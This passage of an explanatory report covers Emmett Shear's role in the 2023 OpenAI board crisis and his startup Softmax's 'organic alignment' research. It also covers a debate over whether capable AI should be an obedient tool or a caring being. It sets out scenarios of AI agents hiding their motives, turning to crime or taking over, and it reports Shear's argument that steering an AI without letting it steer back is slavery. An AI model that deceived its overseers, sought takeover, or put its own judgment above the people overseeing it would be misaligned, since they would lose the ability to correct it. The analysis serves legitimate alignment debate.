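But most of the pressure on the board came from elsewhere, and some of it was there before he arrived. Altman's texts to Murati show that D'Angelo was already looking on Sunday for a "configuration" that the other directors would accept. Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat believable, because people could leave without losing their work or their colleagues. Nadella said publicly on Monday that he was "open to both options" (Taylor, 2023, *OpenAI's new CEO once labeled himself 'super opinionated'*). Sutskever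 changed his mind, which left three directors holding out. Toner said an OpenAI lawyer warned her that she would breach her duties if she stayed on and the company collapsed. Microsoft then influenced the choice of the new board too. GeekWire published texts from that November in which Microsoft executives discussed candidates with Altman, and one of them responded to a name with a "strong, strong no".

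Murati claims a larger role than Shear does. Phoenix Tech reported that in June 2026 she said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to get Altman back. She and Shear agree that his return was the best outcome available. Toner testified that Murati, the first interim chief, was "remarkably passive" after the board dismissed Altman. Her testimony implies that the board's decision might have held if Murati had supported it.

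If Bloomberg was right about the threat to resign, Shear's most useful contribution was probably refusing to help the board uphold Altman's dismissal. The board had already lost Murati's support, and at least two others had reportedly declined the job. Losing a third chief executive within a week would have left it with almost nobody credible to appoint. Given the letter and Microsoft's offer, Altman would very likely have returned anyway, but it might have taken longer and more people might have left first.

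The independent investigation went ahead without Shear. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the full report that Shear had promised. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust with Altman rather than concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

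## What is Softmax trying to do, and what has it produced?

Shear says he told OpenAI when he took the job that he would stay for at most 90 days. He explained why two years later in The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, a recorded discussion with Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. Shear said OpenAI wanted to build a great tool, which he was happy for other people to do, but he wanted to make AI that cares about people. He is attempting that at Softmax.

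### The company and its backers

Softmax probably started as Stem AI. Gutelle (2024) reported in *Former Twitch CEO Emmett Shear has a new AI startup* that Shear had co-founded Stem AI, then unannounced, with Adam Goldstein, a founder of the travel site Hipmunk. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had backed it in a $41 million seed round, according to the database PitchBook. A daily.dev summary of TechCrunch's reporting dates Stem AI to June 2023, five months before Shear went to OpenAI. Neither account mentions Softmax, but Shear is unlikely to have started two AI alignment companies with Goldstein so close together.

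Softmax went public in March 2025, when Shear, Goldstein and a third founder, David Bloomin, gave their first interview about it to the journalist Ashlee Vance for Core Memory. The company had ten people in San Francisco. Vance described it as part research lab and part aspiring money maker. That June, TBPN Digest's *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025) compared its approach to pharmaceutical research, with discoveries first and no business model in the near term.

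Goldstein brought much of the biology. After Hipmunk, he had joined Michael Levin's laboratory at Tufts University to study how cells communicate. Softmax's *Who we are* credits him with bringing the idea of organic alignment into the company's research. Bloomin had spent two decades building large computer systems at Google, Facebook and Asana, and had led research on systems of many AI agents. YesPress names him as the researcher behind MettaGrid, a simulated world for training such agents.

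By November 2026 the company had two founders and 21 other staff. Goldstein's title was now "Board Member and Founder Emeritus", which suggests he no longer works there day to day, though Softmax gives no date or reason for the change. The other outside director is David Langer of the venture firm Lionheart Ventures. Another venture firm, Plural, lists Softmax in its portfolio. Softmax says only that "a small group of individuals and organizations" supports it.

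### The case for organic alignment

The founders set out their reasoning in April 2025 in a mission statement, Softmax's *Align to flourish*. It comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Individuals are aligned when they share fundamental goals.
2. Individuals that depend on one another can come to share the goal of the whole group's flourishing. Liver cells and muscle cells do different jobs, but both serve the body. Animals do something similar in packs, and people do it in families, teams and nations. Softmax calls this organic alignment.
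3. Most AI companies practise hierarchical alignment, in which a person or a set of rules directs the AI. This works until the person or the rules are wrong. It therefore works best when the AI is weak, and worst when the AI is strong and alignment matters most.
4. AI systems are becoming more powerful, and they start out unaligned because there are so many goals they could have.

So Shear thinks AI should learn to align itself as a member of a group, and keep doing so. He told Krier that the members of a family have to keep "re-knitting" it, because a family doesn't become aligned once and for all.

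The argument depends most on its third premise. A cleverer AI can do more damage by following the same mistaken rule, a point Shear made with the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. A mad king needs other people to carry out his orders, and eventually they stop listening or kill him. Someone with a perfectly obedient and very powerful AI would face no such check. Shear therefore thinks a superhuman tool is dangerous even if its owner can control it, whereas an AI that cared about people would refuse a terrible request.

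This is a good argument against handing such a tool to one person. It is a weaker argument against control by several institutions that can check one another, although Shear doubts that even a whole society could safely hold the most powerful tools. Critics have also pointed out that control doesn't have to be rigid, since developers can revise their rules and use one generation of AI to help supervise the next.

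In 2023, Shear put the chance of catastrophe between 5 and 50 percent. He now says Eliezer Yudkowsky is right that "everyone will die" if people build a superhuman tool and try to steer it, but wrong to assume that no other kind of AI is possible. According to Shear, Yudkowsky agrees that organic alignment would work in theory but thinks Softmax is crazy to believe it can succeed.

### Training agents among other agents

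Softmax's method is multi-agent reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions in a simulated world, and training makes the actions that earned a reward more likely. If the world follows fixed rules, what worked before will keep working. In the multi-agent version, several programs, called agents, learn in the same world, and each is part of the others' environment. Suppose one agent learns to gather food while another guards it. If the guard learns that eating the food earns it more reward, the gatherer's strategy stops earning rewards, even though the gatherer hasn't changed. According to Softmax's *research that inspires us*, agents in such a world can't just repeat what worked before and have to learn how to learn.

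Shear hopes that this will give them theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want and believe. He told Krier that people can only give an AI a description of a goal, and the AI has to infer what they meant, weigh that against its other goals and find actions that achieve it. Krier recalled the textbook example of a robot that is told to clean a room and puts the baby in the trash. Shear said the robot is bad at inferring goals, not that it has bad goals. He thinks today's language models are poor at this too, especially in groups, where they don't know when to join a conversation. He would still like chatbots to take part in group chats, because a chatbot that talks to one person mostly reflects that person back, which he compares to the pool of Narcissus, and it can't do that with five people at once.

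Shear wants to teach agents theory of mind the way companies train language models, first training them on an enormous range of text and then adapting them to a task such as writing emails. Softmax would train agents on every kind of social situation it can create, including forming teams, breaking them up and changing the rules, and then adapt them to particular uses. One difficulty is that people had already written the text for language models, whereas Softmax has to invent its social situations, and its agents can only learn what the games contain.

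According to its mission statement, Softmax plans to start with small groups of simple agents. A group that aligns well would act as a single larger agent, and several of these larger agents would form the training ground for more capable agents, which would learn to align in turn. Softmax would repeat the cycle until the agents could align with people. This process would make agents more capable as well as better aligned, so if the alignment part failed, Softmax might only have made them more capable.

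Shear was more modest with Krier, saying that the agents would at first have "an animal level of care" and that he didn't know whether they could ever reach a human level. He said it would be an incredible achievement to make a digital creature that cared about its pack the way a dog does, and he imagined one guarding his computer against scams.

### The red button and the blue button

*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), published on Softmax's site, explains what the company wants agents to learn through a poll that had spread on X. In the poll, everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live.

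Suppose there are 101 players, you and 100 others:

| How many others press blue | If you press red | If you press blue |
|---|---|---|
| 51 or more | Everyone lives | Everyone lives |
| Exactly 50 | You live, and those 50 die | Everyone lives |
| 49 or fewer | You live, and they die | You die with them |

Pressing red is the better choice if you care only about your own survival, because you always live. Agarwal put the middle row in a footnote and judged that red would still be better under most assumptions. But the middle row matters a lot if you value other people's lives as much as your own. Suppose every number of blue presses from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Pressing blue then kills you in 50 cases out of 101 and saves 50 other people in one case, so the expected loss and gain are equal. Blue is better if you expect a very close vote, and red is better if you expect a large red majority.

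This supports Agarwal's main point that the right choice depends on who else is playing. Everyone survives if all 101 players press red or if at least 51 press blue, so blue can save everyone even if up to 50 people are frightened, selfish or confused. The worst outcome is a near-even split in which 50 people press blue and die.

Agarwal reported that language models often chose blue when they answered quickly and moved towards red when they reasoned at length, though small changes in wording could change their answers. He thinks the quick answers repeat habits of cooperation from human writing, while the longer ones come from treating the poll like a maths problem. Neither involves finding out what the other players are like. He proposes to train agents in social environments where they must reason about one another and keep cooperation going, and calls this "Reinforcement Learning from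 Social Evolution".

The outcome of the game also depends heavily on what the designers reward. If agents score points only for their own survival, red never scores worse than blue, so training can push them towards red but not towards blue. To get agents that press blue, the designers would have to reward the group's survival or let players build reputations over many rounds. They would then be choosing the agents' goal indirectly, which would make Softmax's approach closer to hierarchical alignment than the company suggests.

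### Would the agents really care about people?

Critics have asked why Softmax's training should produce agents that value cooperation for itself. An agent that cooperates to earn rewards might stop cooperating when the rewards stop. Shear's theory of care makes the critics' question harder to answer. He guessed that caring about something comes down to how closely its condition correlates with reward, or, for an animal, with survival and reproduction. On that theory, an AI would care about people because they had affected its rewards. But human care presumably evolved in much the same way, and people look after strangers who can never repay them. So care can outlast the conditions that produced it, but Softmax would need to show that this happens in its agents.

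A related worry is that the AIs might come to see people as parasites. Organic alignment depends on members of the group needing one another, and Softmax expects AI systems to become "eventually our equals and perhaps beyond". An AI that could maintain its own computers and power supply might not need people at all. Shear hopes AIs will learn that everything that lives and wants to thrive, including people, deserves the chance. But that principle is much broader than loyalty to a group you depend on, and the mission statement does not explain how an agent would get from that loyalty to the broader principle.

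Groups of people have also produced tyrants such as Stalin and Mao. Agarwal concedes that bodies get cancer and that human societies have practised slavery and factory farming. He adds that AI agents might get better at hiding their motives in an arms race. Shear told a critic online that a body needs both cells that mostly try to stay aligned and an immune system for the ones that don't. He regards an AI that tries to take over everything as a cancer. In the good future he described to Krier, some AIs turn to crime and an AI police force catches them. That works only if defence keeps up with attack. Human police can still be effective when they arrive late because most criminals do limited damage, but a very capable AI might do something irreversible before it is caught.

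The biological examples are weaker evidence than they look. Evolution never designed an organism from the top down, but it can't plan ahead, so this doesn't show much about whether engineers should. A body's cells also have nearly identical genes, which gives them a common interest that people and AIs lack. Families and teams are closer to what Softmax has in mind, but companies have managers and nations have laws, so human groups usually combine organic alignment with a lot of hierarchy.

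### Krier's case for tools

Krier agreed with part of this. He too rejected the idea of writing down ten commandments for AI and considering the problem solved. He said that people discover their values over time, and that liberal democracy lets them do so while they disagree. But he wanted an AI to follow instructions, and he thought that even an AI more intelligent than people could remain a tool that extends what its users can do.

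Shear objected that if such an AI is a being, steering it without letting it steer back is slavery. He thinks any AI with general intelligence will be a being, since it can think and judge for itself. Krier saw no reason why more intelligence should bring a right to more care. He argued that a program that says it is hungry is not in the same position as a hungry person, and that physical make-up matters too, because people can't copy themselves and usually die if stabbed.

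Shear asked several times what observation would change Krier's mind. Krier said he was open to changing it but would have to think about what that would take. Shear's own test is to get to know a system over a long time and examine its internal workings. He would look for states that the system keeps returning to, and for several layers in which it models its own states, which he thinks pleasure, pain and thought require. He is sure that today's language models don't have all of these. Krier found part of the test circular, because it starts from whether Shear feels care for the system. He also pointed out that mistakes in either direction are harmful, since people could waste concern on machines that feel nothing.

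Shear made a stronger case than Krier on method, because some evidence should be able to change a belief about who can suffer. But he did not show that anything with general intelligence must have experiences, and he allowed that a very smart tool might have no meaningful pleasure or pain. His argument about obedient AI and human folly doesn't depend on that claim about intelligence, and Krier said little against the argument.

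### Coworlds, and results so far

In 2026 Softmax opened its training worlds to the public. *Train, eval, test, repeat* invites people to work with a coding agent (an AI that writes and runs software) to build players for multiplayer games called "coworlds". The players compete in leagues with ranked matches and public replays. Users can compare Claude with Codex as the agent, change its instructions or memory, or train their own model. They can also publish new coworlds on Softmax's servers for free.

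This gives Softmax many more games and opponents than 23 people could invent, which should help with the shortage of social situations. But a league table also encourages something close to what Agarwal had warned against, rewarding agents to "win this episode at any cost". A player can climb the table by cooperating if the game requires it, but its rank doesn't show whether it cooperates for any reason besides winning. Softmax says that the skills agents learn in the games, such as negotiation, "carry into the real world", but offers no measurements to support this.

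Bloomin and Shear published two essays in October 2026. "Origins of Trust" is about two theories of where trust in AI systems comes from. "The Field of AI Alignment" reviews the main approaches and the assumptions, funders and weaknesses of each. Softmax lists both under *Essays and research*. The other six items there are the mission statement, the button essay, a reading list and three short pieces from spring 2025, two of which credit Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 as Shear's co-author. None of the eight is presented as a paper with experimental results. Softmax also lists, under *Media*, a technical talk from July 2025 on using multi-agent training to evolve cooperation. Later that year, Shear told Krier that the company had made "some really interesting progress", but he gave no figures.

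As Softmax now puts it, its central claim is that agents that stay aligned with each other are the kind that will stay aligned with people. Researchers could test this by training two sets of equally capable agents, one in social worlds and one alone, and then putting both in unfamiliar situations where they would benefit from betraying a person. Softmax has not listed a result of this kind. Shear told Krier that he would react with "thank God" if another company solved the problem first.
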